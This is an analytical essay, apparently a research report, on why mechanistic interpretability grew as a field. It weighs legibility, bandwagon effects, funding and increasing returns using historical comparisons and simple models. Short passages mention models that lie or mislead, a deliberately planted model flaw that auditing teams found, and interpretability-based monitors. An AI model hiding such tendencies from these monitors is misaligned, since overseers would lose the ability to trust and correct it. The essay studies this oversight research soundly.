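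MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found that mentors ranked 13 of Nanda's 23 trainees in the summer 2026 pool, or 57 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of all finalists for empirical research. Nanda had chosen the trainees himself and may have ranked some of them, so the gap does not measure how much they learned from his training course.

If the field had become better at training people, later scholars should have done better than earlier ones. MATS mentors rated their scholars between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 on average in each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. These ratings cover every topic, and mentors may have raised their standards as scholars improved. Nanda found his mid-2025 scholars notably more productive than their predecessors, but his best guess was that language models had become good enough to speed up their work.

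## Testing whether outsiders could easily judge the work

To get a grant, a supervisor or a job, a newcomer has to convince someone that their work is worth supporting, and that person often works in another field. According to the legibility explanation, mechanistic interpretability grew because such people could see what it was for and tell when a project had worked. If so, a foundation choosing between research agendas, or a professor choosing between students' proposals, would have favoured interpretability over equally good work that was harder to follow.

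This kind of growth doesn't require increasing returns, because researchers don't get more done when a funder understands their work. But understanding what a project is for is much easier than judging whether it succeeded, and there is less evidence that outsiders could judge success.

### Four signs of legible work

An outsider can check whether a field's goal can be stated in one sentence, whether a picture or demonstration can show its results, whether its projects finish in months, and whether those projects suit the standards reviewers already use.

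Interpretability does very well on the first. In his text for the 2021 call, which Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah states the aim in one sentence and compares a network's parameters to the assembly instructions of a complex program. In one of his hypothetical examples of future success, researchers find that a group of neurons making up only 0.1 per cent of a model does all its social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would show up there. A grant officer with no background in machine learning could see why that would matter.

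In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would reveal problems such as a tendency to lie. Developers would then treat the model and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient.

The results also make good pictures. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars takes input from one that detects wheels, and the connection is positive only at the bottom of the image, where a car's wheels are. Amodei describes Golden Gate Claude, a model in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. In October 2026 Anthropic released an improved tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, with an interactive demonstration. Anthropic also gives the public one-sentence summaries of its research, such as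 one about training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. Anyone can follow that sentence, but few readers could check whether "thoughts" is the right word for what the researchers found.

Olah recommended that newcomers study new features and circuits, which he called "comparatively low research risk", because a researcher could reliably find an interesting feature, study the circuit behind it and have something to report. Several Circuits articles came with code notebooks for reproducing their results, although one reader, Evan Murphy, commented that just finding the notebooks took longer than expected.

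The fit with existing review standards is the weakest of the four. Reviewers of machine-learning papers often look for a method that beats earlier ones on a shared benchmark, and the first description of a circuit has no earlier score to beat.

### Judging whether a project worked

Olah suggested three ways to show that researchers fully understand a network. They could explain every neuron in terms of the neurons before it, explain every weight, or rebuild the network by hand from the theory alone. He wrote that researchers had roughly achieved all three for one part of InceptionV1, the circuits that detect curves.

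The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), was more cautious about the same result. He agreed that replacing part of a network without making it perform worse would be very strong evidence of understanding. In the curve experiment, switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and a handwritten replacement recovered half of the loss. Christiano warned that the sample was so small that this could be noise, though he doubted it was all noise. He also thought a crude imitation of the neurons might have done as well.

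Christiano supported the agenda and gave Olah a lot of credit for it, so this was a disagreement between two well-informed supporters. A foundation officer or a professor from another field could hardly have settled it.

Christiano suggested finishing the work on curve detectors as a good first project, but his biggest concern was that it would be hard and "not adequately appreciated". Olah had a different kind of project in mind when he called the research risk low. Describing a new feature is quick and produces a good picture, whereas showing that the description could replace the original takes much longer. Funders and reviewers who rewarded what they could easily see would have encouraged describing new features more than testing the descriptions in this way.

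Convincing pictures can also be wrong. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes saliency maps that seemed to highlight the most important parts of an image. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they revealed little about what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they tried another dataset. Exposing both errors took further experiments, and an outsider who saw only the original results would have had little reason to doubt them.

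### A bandwagon in cancer research

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura studied a field that spread partly because other people could easily take it up. From the late 1970s, many US cancer researchers turned to oncogenes, altered versions of normal genes that can make a cell cancerous. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students and funders, and observed laboratories.

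She attributes the spread to a package that combined a theory of cancer with standard methods for manipulating DNA. The package gave researchers "doable" problems, which a laboratory could tackle with equipment it had or could get cheaply, and the results were ones its funders and colleagues wanted. One researcher described the work as three logical steps, which were to identify a protein, clone its gene and sequence the gene. Separating pieces of DNA used to take a centrifuge and "golden hands", but such experiments became common once laboratories could buy standard equipment. By 1982, researchers could follow recipes in manuals.

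The theory was also easy to explain to the people who controlled the money. Vincent DeVita, director of the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics". So he would get their attention by pointing at a congressman and saying that he and the congressman both had genes believed to cause cancer.

Between 1983 and 1987, the number of oncogene projects funded by the National Institutes of Health rose from 54 to 648, and their annual funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. The agency created the category only in 1983, so some of the increase may be older research under a new label, as in interpretability.

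The parallel with mechanistic interpretability is closest for tools. Cancer laboratories could order ready-made DNA probes, much as interpretability researchers can download sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's October 2026 tool is a drop-in replacement for the previous version, so existing users can switch easily. Career pressures were similar too. A senior cancer researcher told Fujimura that young scientists joined bandwagons because they needed data quickly to win grants, and that this made their science more superficial.

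Fujimura also found that people could be enthusiastic about work they couldn't judge. At one conference, a talk promoting oncogenes awed most of the cell biologists in the audience, but they couldn't evaluate the difficulties in the data.

The parallel with cancer research is weaker for the beginning of mechanistic interpretability. Cancer research already had many established laboratories, and the National Cancer Institute alone had a budget of $1.2 billion in 1984. Some of the first to switch were tumour virologists, who needed a new direction because critics had attacked their programme and its funding had shrunk. Mechanistic interpretability had far less money and drew many of its early members from outside the field. It also had no widely shared package of methods when Olah wrote his text in 2021, so Fujimura's account better fits its growth after 2022.

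Fujimura's "bandwagon" includes productivity gains as well as imitation. Standard tools let a laboratory do more experiments on the same budget, which can be a source of increasing returns. She found that by 1984 people were joining mainly because others had, but the tools had already spread by then. So even if interpretability's growth matched her case exactly, that would not show that it grew without increasing returns. And because she studied one field that succeeded, her evidence cannot show whether equally promising fields that were harder for outsiders to judge failed to grow.

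### Comparing research topics

If fields grew because outsiders could easily judge their work, the safety topics that are easiest to judge should be among the largest. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted the papers on each topic at the three main machine-learning conferences. The table gives those counts and roughly how someone might recognise success in each topic.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | What success looks like |
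|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | An explanation matches what the model does, though researchers disagree on how to check |
| Alignment training | 457 | A model behaves better on tests |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | A model withstands inputs designed to fool it |
| Red-teaming | 286 | A model does something it should have refused to do |
| Agent foundations | 27 | A theory is sound and turns out to apply to real AI systems |

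The best evidence for this explanation is the contrast with agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Interpretability has 24 times as many papers as agent foundations. MATS tells applicants that theoretical projects typically take longer than empirical ones and that it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends.

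But the ratio also depends on where researchers publish. MATS lists the intended audiences for this theoretical work as specialist communities, teams at AI companies and academic venues for formal research. Let R be the amount of research on a topic and p the share of it that appears at the three conferences. Using i for interpretability and a for agent foundations, the ratio of papers is

657/27 = (Rᵢ/Rₐ) × (pᵢ/pₐ).

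If three fifths of interpretability research appeared at these conferences but only a tenth of agent foundations research did, interpretability would be about four times as large as agent foundations, not 24 times. These shares are invented, but they show how much of the gap publishing habits could explain. If the two topics were the same size, agent foundations research would have to be 24 times less likely to appear there, which seems too large a difference for publishing habits alone to explain.

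*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has a count of events that does not depend on conference papers, and it also shows activity shifting from agent foundations towards interpretability, evaluations and AI control. However, such counts tend to favour legible fields. Arb Research, which compiles a survey of AI safety, says it tries to include early work that is hard to follow but ends up capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems". Even an accurate count would not isolate the effect of legibility, because the language-model boom and open weights helped interpretability much more than agent foundations.

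Adversarial robustness and red-teaming count against the explanation. It is easier to check whether an attack on a model worked than whether an explanation of a circuit is correct, yet each of these topics has less than half as many papers as interpretability. Robustness was the largest safety topic until 2022, and interpretability overtook it.

Funders also support work whose success is hard to measure. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, annual funding for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Nobody can easily tell whether a policy project prevented harm, so these funders must have been willing to pay for work on a problem they considered important even without a clear test of success.

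A more direct test would use the reviews that ICLR publishes, because the number of accepted papers cannot show whether outsiders and specialists agree. If outsiders find interpretability easy to judge, reviewers who work on other topics should give an interpretability paper scores close to those specialists give, and the gap between the two groups should be smaller than for other kinds of papers.

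### The years on blogs and forums

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP interpretability researchers did not know the community existed. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing because they feared the research would help others build more dangerous models. Academics can't have been drawn to work they had never seen, so how easily they could judge it explains little of the field's early growth.

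A defender of the explanation could say that the early audience was people worried about AI risk, including funders and potential newcomers. These people did read the forums, and an illustrated post with no page limit may have been easier for them to follow than a conference paper. Academics would then have become interested after mid-2023, when the community began to publish more at conferences.

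The timing fits, since preprints doubled in 2024. But some of that rise probably came from existing members changing where they published. The two audiences also partly overlapped, since several awards from the 2021 call went to university researchers.

When NLP researchers did read the mechanistic community's papers, many did not find them very original. Some complained publicly that the community was reinventing or rediscovering existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, called one paper important but said it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. These outsiders were unusually well qualified to judge. They found some results exciting, including induction heads, but originality does not seem to have been the main reason they adopted the field's label.

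Legibility also doesn't easily explain when growth sped up. Olah's goal was as clear in October 2021 as in 2025, yet the number of interpretability preprints grew slowly in 2022 and very fast in 2025. A clear goal more plausibly influenced which topic people chose once something else, such as ChatGPT, had made them want to study language models.

### Whether the results earned the growth

The field may also have grown because its research was good. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject this, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" despite more than a decade of effort and millions of dollars. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which later raised hopes, did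 worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

They also doubt that the original goal is achievable. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to use would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They think the field attracts mathematically minded people who like neat, complete explanations, and that it gets more attention than its record deserves because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers favour it.

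Some of the failures they cite come from other research, including saliency maps, which Olah had distinguished from his own work. They recommend representation engineering instead, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. This also counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical definition. Hendrycks had co-written the paper on this approach that Belinkov criticised, and Saphra and Wiegreffe use it as an example of friction with the mechanistic community. So part of the dispute is more about which internal methods work than about whether it is worth looking inside models at all.

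Amodei argues that interpretability has progressed. Anthropic's researchers could at first make little sense of most neurons in language models, but by 2024 they had found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They then traced how features combine. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

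Amodei had a stake in the field's growth, since his essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. But he acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value, and wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had stronger evidence of the work's merit than a striking demonstration, because it was using the work to get answers it needed. Lindsey writes that the team has put significant effort into finding out why Claude misbehaved in real incidents. Anthropic also runs monitors built on tools that translate its models' internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

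Most of these uses, however, rely on a partial view of what a model is doing, so they do not vindicate the goal of complete reverse-engineering that Olah described in 2021. That goal was the easiest to explain to outsiders, but it has proved difficult to reach and did not produce the most useful results.

These uses also came too late to have attracted most of the people who joined the field, which had already grown greatly by 2025. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, those people came for the intellectual appeal, the money or the attention. If Amodei is right, many of them saw real scientific progress and correctly expected it to become useful. On either view, they joined before they could judge the practical results, so a clear and attractive goal influenced them more than it would have in a mature field.

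Workshop submissions kept rising steeply after Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders and after Hendrycks and Hiscott published their criticism in May 2025. Some newcomers may have already committed to a project or disagreed with the critics, but the continued rise is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the field grew because outsiders could easily tell when its projects had worked.

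Even if the results did justify the growth, that would not establish increasing returns, because a field can be well worth joining when each new researcher adds only as much as the last. Olah did claim increasing returns in 2021, writing that each feature researchers understand makes connected features, and similar ones in later models, easier to study. He estimated that researchers had by then reverse-engineered about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons. If these gains had accumulated quickly enough, complete understanding should have come closer every year. Instead, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind stopped making it their main aim, although the models they wanted to understand had also become much larger and more capable.

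## Combining the explanations and sizing what is left

The language-model boom, grants, company money, open weights, career rewards and legibility probably all helped mechanistic interpretability grow. These causes also affected one another. More capable models gave funders a reason to spend more on safety research, some of that money paid for training places and jobs, and companies released open weights as part of the boom. Adding up the separate effects would therefore count some papers several times. For example, a paper on Llama by a student who joined the field in 2024 on a grant-funded fellowship would count toward at least three of the explanations.

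### When two causes need each other

To illustrate the difficulty, the table gives the yearly number of papers in an invented field, with and without a language-model boom and a grant programme.

| | No grants | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | 10 | 15 |
| Boom | 40 | 100 |

The field publishes 10 papers with neither cause and 100 with both, a difference of 90. If an analyst counts the boom first, it adds 30 papers (from 10 to 40) and the grants add the other 60. If the analyst counts the grants first, they add only 5 and the boom adds 85. The boom therefore accounts for 33 or 94 per cent of the growth, depending only on the order.

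The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order:

boom = (30 + 85)/2 = 57.5

grants = (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5

The two results add up to 90, but they don't show how much the causes depended on each other. The boom alone adds 30 papers and grants alone add 5, so the other 55 needed both. The Shapley method gives each cause half of those 55. If the funder withdrew, the field would lose 60 papers (the 5 from grants alone and the 55 that needed both), though someone who saw only the averages might expect it to lose 32.5.

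The method also assumes that each cause could be removed without affecting the others. But if the boom caused the grants, then without the boom there would have been no grants, and the field would have stayed at 10 papers. All 90 added papers would then be due to the boom, even though 60 of them also needed the grants. This fits the large grants of 2025 better than it fits Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which came more than a year before ChatGPT.

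A Shapley calculation for the real field would need far more information. Six causes can be present or absent in 64 combinations and counted in 720 orders. History provides reasonable evidence about at most two of the combinations: the field around 2020, when most of the causes were weak, and the field in 2026, when all of them were strong. A few episodes in between add a little evidence. For example, preprints tripled between 2022 and 2024 while technical safety grants fell, so the field could evidently keep growing for a while without growth in grants.

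*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as would be expected from its grants at the average rate of preprints per dollar. This ratio is too high, because it counts only about $1 million in interpretability grants, while those identifiable by title alone total at least $6.5 million. Using the larger sum reduces the ratio to about six. Even that sum leaves out most fellowship money, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts under field-building, the largest category at $326 million. Direct grants to interpretability therefore seem to explain little of the growth on their own, but money for training could have had a much larger effect in combination with the boom.

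### How large the residual could be

Nobody can measure every cause separately, so a more practical approach is to divide out the growth of a larger body of research and see how much is left. The table shows the results for interpretability preprints, which rose from 81 in 2022 to 657 in 2025. The residual is the growth factor multiplied by the correction and divided by the baseline.

| | Low | Middle | High |
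|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Correction for relabelling | × 0.78 | × 0.89 | none |
| Baseline | ÷ 6.1 (language-model preprints) | ÷ 3.0 (computation and language preprints) | ÷ 1.9 (computer science preprints) |
| Residual | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Residual's part of logarithmic growth | 2% | 42% | 69% |

In the middle set, the field was 2.4 times as large as it would have been if it had grown only as fast as research on computation and language. That amounts to about 340 extra preprints in 2025, compared with about 500 in the high set and fewer than 20 in the low set.

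Nobody has measured relabelling, so the corrections are illustrative. The middle set assumes that relabelled work rose from 10 to 20 per cent of the preprints, and the low set assumes a rise from 10 to 30 per cent. There is no correction for AI-written papers, because the baselines contain them too.

The baseline affects the result most. Without any correction, changing the baseline from computer science to language-model research reduces the residual from 4.3 to 1.3. With the computer science baseline, the strongest correction reduces it only to 3.3. Relabelling would have as large an effect as the change of baseline only if relabelled work had risen from 10 to 72 per cent of the preprints, which is hard to believe.

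The residual could be lower than in the low set, which assumes that language-model preprints continued through 2025 at their first-quarter pace. If their yearly number doubled again instead, the residual would fall to about 0.65, meaning that interpretability grew less than language-model research.

A narrower baseline can make the residual even smaller. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's judgements of their answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 43 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2022 and 1,777 in 2025, a 41-fold rise. Interpretability's size relative to that topic fell to a fifth of its 2022 level. But RLHF became a standard way to train commercial models, so its growth is a poor guide to how interpretability would have grown without increasing returns. A baseline should cover many topics so that no single topic's success dominates it.

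The high set is the least convincing of the three, because much of computer science has little to do with language models. A residual between about 1 and 2.4 is more realistic for interpretability preprints. The residual for papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" may be larger than the residual in the low set, because these papers grew faster than language-model papers at leading conferences, although from a very small number.

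### A check against ICML

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop provides a separate check because ICML hosted it in both 2024 and 2026. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports over 2,600 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5 per cent, which implies roughly 9,500 submissions. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 24,661 submissions, about 2.6 times as many. Total attendance rose about 2.5-fold, from 9,095 to 22,789.

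Workshop submissions rose 5.6-fold over the same two years, which leaves a residual of about 2.1. Removing the surplus single-author papers lowers the workshop's growth to 4.6-fold and the residual to 1.8, but this calculation makes no such correction to the ICML figure.

ICML probably needs a correction too. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes growing concern about researchers who submit many small variations on the same idea, a problem that generative AI makes worse. If the workshop and ICML need the same proportional correction, the residual returns to 2.1.

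Either figure overstates how much growth increasing returns could explain, because ICML covers all of machine learning. Part of the remaining growth must come from the shift towards language models within machine learning, which neither the submission totals nor the attendance figures measure.

### What the residual still contains

The residual is an upper limit on increasing returns because it still includes whatever grants, company money, open weights, careers and legibility added beyond the general boom. Removing papers with a known link to a safety organisation or funder would not lower that limit. The number of papers without such a link grew faster, so the remaining growth would look larger, even though grants and training could have helped cause it.

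The residual also varied by year. For every 100 AI safety preprints in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, there were about 20 on interpretability in 2021, 19 in 2022, 14 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The two counts come from separate searches, so these ratios are not exact shares. Interpretability seems to have shrunk relative to safety research from 2021 to 2024, even as it grew quickly, and then partly recovered in 2025.

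If increasing returns made the field outgrow its neighbours, they must have become strong enough only in about 2025. That is possible, since the first Gemma Scope came out in July 2024 and would have helped many people at once. But coding agents also improved around that time, and the researchers who had become interested in language models after ChatGPT were finishing their first projects.

### The reflection problem

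Even a large residual would not be evidence of increasing returns, because a bandwagon can also produce one. Newcomers who join for a job, or because their friends did, can add as many papers as those attracted by better tools.

Totals cannot even establish that researchers influenced one another's decisions to join. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the general difficulty the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour reflects what its members do. For example, teenagers at a school may drop out because their classmates do, or simply because they live in similar circumstances.

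A simple version of Manski's model shows why the total is ambiguous. Let y be a person's chance of entering the field, ȳ the average chance among similar people, and z the strength of an outside event such as the release of ChatGPT. Then

y = bȳ + cz,

where b measures the influence of other people's decisions and c the direct effect of the event. If everyone faces the same event, each person's chance equals the average, so

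ȳ = cz / (1 − b).

The next table gives three ways for 6 per cent of a group to enter.

| Influence of others (b) | Direct effect of the event (cz) | Share who enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 6% |

In the first row, nobody influences anybody else. In the last row, the event alone would have brought in only 1.2 per cent, and the rest of the 6 per cent came because others did. An analyst who sees only the 6 per cent cannot tell which row is correct.

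Comparing several groups would solve this only if the analyst knew whose behaviour each person pays attention to, and Manski shows that the analyst cannot learn this from data on behaviour alone. In his example, a researcher records students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with each student's achievement mirroring the group's and ability having no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that students compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data will be consistent with students having no influence on each other.

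A newcomer to interpretability might pay attention to fellow students, former MATS fellows, researchers at Anthropic or people who post about their results online. These groups grew at different rates, so an analyst who chose the wrong one could easily find influence that didn't exist or miss influence that was strong.

Manski finds that even an analyst who knows the right group cannot identify the effect if the characteristics that define the groups fully determine those that affect behaviour directly, or are unrelated to them. The two sets of characteristics need to be moderately related.

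Testing whether the field's size in one year predicts entry in the next gives an estimate of b that depends on the delay the analyst assumes. Manski warns that this test works only if the analyst already knows how long influence takes, and that studies rarely provide evidence for the delay they assume. Someone who published a first interpretability paper in 2025 could have chosen the topic in response to the state of the field in 2023, or to a conversation three months earlier.

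People also cannot respond to a total they do not know. Newcomers may have known only that a friend had won a fellowship or that a software library had made an experiment easy. Asking them why they joined would provide evidence that the totals do not, and Manski recommends relying on such stated reasons and on experiments.

A fellowship programme would suit such an experiment because it has many more qualified applicants than places. It could choose at random among applicants of similar quality, then assign those it accepted to interpretability groups of different sizes. If fellows in larger groups did better research, that would be evidence that researchers make one another more productive. If they were only more likely to stay in the field, status or friendship would be a simpler explanation. The result might not apply to the whole field, since most of its members never work in the same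 office.

### Growth that looks like an epidemic

The same ambiguity affects the epidemic model that Bettencourt and colleagues fitted to their six fields. It has four groups. Susceptible people (S) might take up the idea, exposed people (E) have met it and are learning to use it, infected people (I) publish on it, and recovered people (R) have stopped. With N as the total of all four, the equations are

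dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here Λ is the rate at which new potential researchers arrive, β measures how effectively publishing researchers pass the idea on, and 1/κ is the average time spent learning it. Repeated contact can shorten the learning period, and ρ measures how strongly it does so. 1/γ is how long people keep publishing. For some fields, Bettencourt and colleagues replaced ΛN with a constant number of arrivals per year.

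These equations don't describe how much anyone produces, so the model could fit fields with increasing and diminishing returns equally well. A close fit is also limited evidence for the model, because it has five rates and four starting numbers to adjust, and a cumulative count of authors is usually a smooth curve.

The fit does not establish how people entered a field, either. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues got a good fit by assuming that new potential researchers arrived only from 1990 onwards. They acknowledge that a longer learning process or a changing contact rate might also have worked, and that they would need better data, such as doctoral records, to tell whether a field grew by attracting new people or by converting many already available. That distinction matters for interpretability because it attracted newcomers from outside machine learning, while many NLP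 researchers adopted its name.

The model's reproductive number, β/γ, is the average number of people each adopter passes the idea to. The next table compares it with the exponent α that relates new papers to new authors.

| Field | Reproductive number | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Prions | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 1.37 (later years) |
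| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 1.28 |

Fields with higher reproductive numbers tend to have higher exponents, which gives some support to a link between contagious growth and increasing returns. But six fields is a very small sample, and the pattern may come from the kinds of field involved, since the two with exponents below 1 are both biomedical. Bird flu and cosmic strings also had almost the same reproductive number but exponents on opposite sides of 1.

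Bettencourt and colleagues found that the relation between papers and authors stayed much the same as each field grew, except in quantum computing, where it changed. They take this to suggest that recruitment is the main driver of scientific development. An increasing-returns explanation also requires that higher productivity itself brings people in, which their model does not test. They suggest a version of the model in which having more active researchers speeds up recruitment, but that link could reflect a livelier job market as easily as better tools.

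Submissions per first author at the interpretability workshop rose from about 1.03 in 2024 to between 1.10 and 1.19 in 2026, which gives a crude exponent between about 1.04 and 1.10. This looks like slightly increasing returns and is close to the exponents for economics, physics and mathematics, which are just above 1.

But the whole increase comes from people who were first author on more than one submission, and those submissions contained more AI-written text than average. Better writing tools could explain the increase even if the field's size had no effect. The calculation also uses all first authors, whereas Bettencourt and colleagues used authors who were new to the field.

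### What would tell a bandwagon from increasing returns

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens to individual researchers as the field grows.

| Observation | Increasing returns | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a newcomer's first project | Falls faster than in similar topics for work of the same quality | Falls no faster than in similar topics |
| Progress on a fixed problem | Speeds up as people build on one another's work | Depends little on the field's size |
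| Duplicated work | Stays low enough for output per person to rise | Often rises as people crowd into the same topics |
| Response to a useful tool that gets little publicity | More people enter once they can do better work | Few people enter until the topic becomes prestigious |
| Output of those who stay when others leave | Falls | Stays the same, or rises if there was crowding |

It would be fairly easy to study how long a first project takes. Suppose such a project took six months in 2022 and three in 2024, while a project of similar quality in a slower-growing topic went from six months to four. Interpretability's growth cannot explain the two months saved in both topics, but increasing returns might explain the extra month saved in interpretability.

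AI agents make this comparison harder for later years. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) demonstrates MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks whether automated interpretability research followed its plan and whether its results are reproducible and generalise. Tan calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the findings causally. If so, agents may reduce the resources needed for interpretability projects more than for other projects, even if the number of human researchers stays the same. A comparison of projects from 2022 to 2024 would mostly avoid this problem.

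Quality is harder to measure than cost, and a project can cost less because it is worse. Fixed problems make quality easier to compare because the standard for success does not change. The Alignment Research Center's set of tiny networks includes one with 432 parameters that its researchers tried and failed to explain fully. If an outside team explained it by combining methods from several other groups, that would be a small piece of evidence for increasing returns, but a solution by one capable AI agent working from first principles would not.

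Publicity and tools sometimes arrive at different times, which allows another test. In May 2024, Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude drew attention to sparse autoencoders without giving outsiders a new research tool. Gemma Scope gave them one about two months later. A jump in newcomers after Golden Gate Claude would suggest a bandwagon, while a jump after Gemma Scope, especially among people who used it and got better results, would suggest increasing returns. Yearly counts are too coarse to separate the two events. Even monthly counts would have to be combined with data on when each project began, because some projects take much longer than others.

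Collaboration is also worth measuring, though it would be weaker evidence. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur mapped co-authorship in eight fields and found that the networks start as small, disconnected groups and change structure as the field develops. A more connected network gives researchers more opportunities to help one another. The rising share of single-author submissions at the interpretability workshop suggests less collaboration, but people who work alone can still use other researchers' tools, and AI writing probably explains some of the rise.

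Departures would be especially informative because they reverse the change that increasing returns are supposed to produce. Suppose a fifth of a field's researchers leave, and those who remain are as able as those who left. If the production function F(n) has an exponent of 1.3, output per remaining researcher falls by about 6 per cent. It stays the same if the exponent is 1 and rises by about 5 per cent if the exponent is 0.8. Differences this small would be hard to detect in a field whose output nobody can measure well.

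The reason people leave also matters. If they leave because a topic has run out of good problems, those who stay will do worse too, whether or not losing colleagues affects their work. The ideal case to study is a departure caused by something unrelated to the quality of the research, such as a change in a funder's priorities or a company suddenly closing a team.

MATS came close to providing one when it cut interpretability's share of its winter 2024–25 cohort to make room for evaluations, oversight and control, even though the topic was still popular. That left 18 interpretability scholars, down from about 28 a year earlier. If interpretability scholars depended heavily on one another, mentors should have rated the smaller group's work lower relative to other topics. But 18 people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and they could still draw on the rest of the field.

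Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders in March 2025 involved fewer people but may have had a greater effect on other researchers, because many of them used tools its team had built. Those who continued with the method could still use the first Gemma Scope, and the company released a second version later that year. A fall in their productivity would therefore suggest that they had relied on the team's advice and new ideas. If their productivity did not fall, the finished tools may have been enough. That would not rule out increasing returns, because the tools came from the field.
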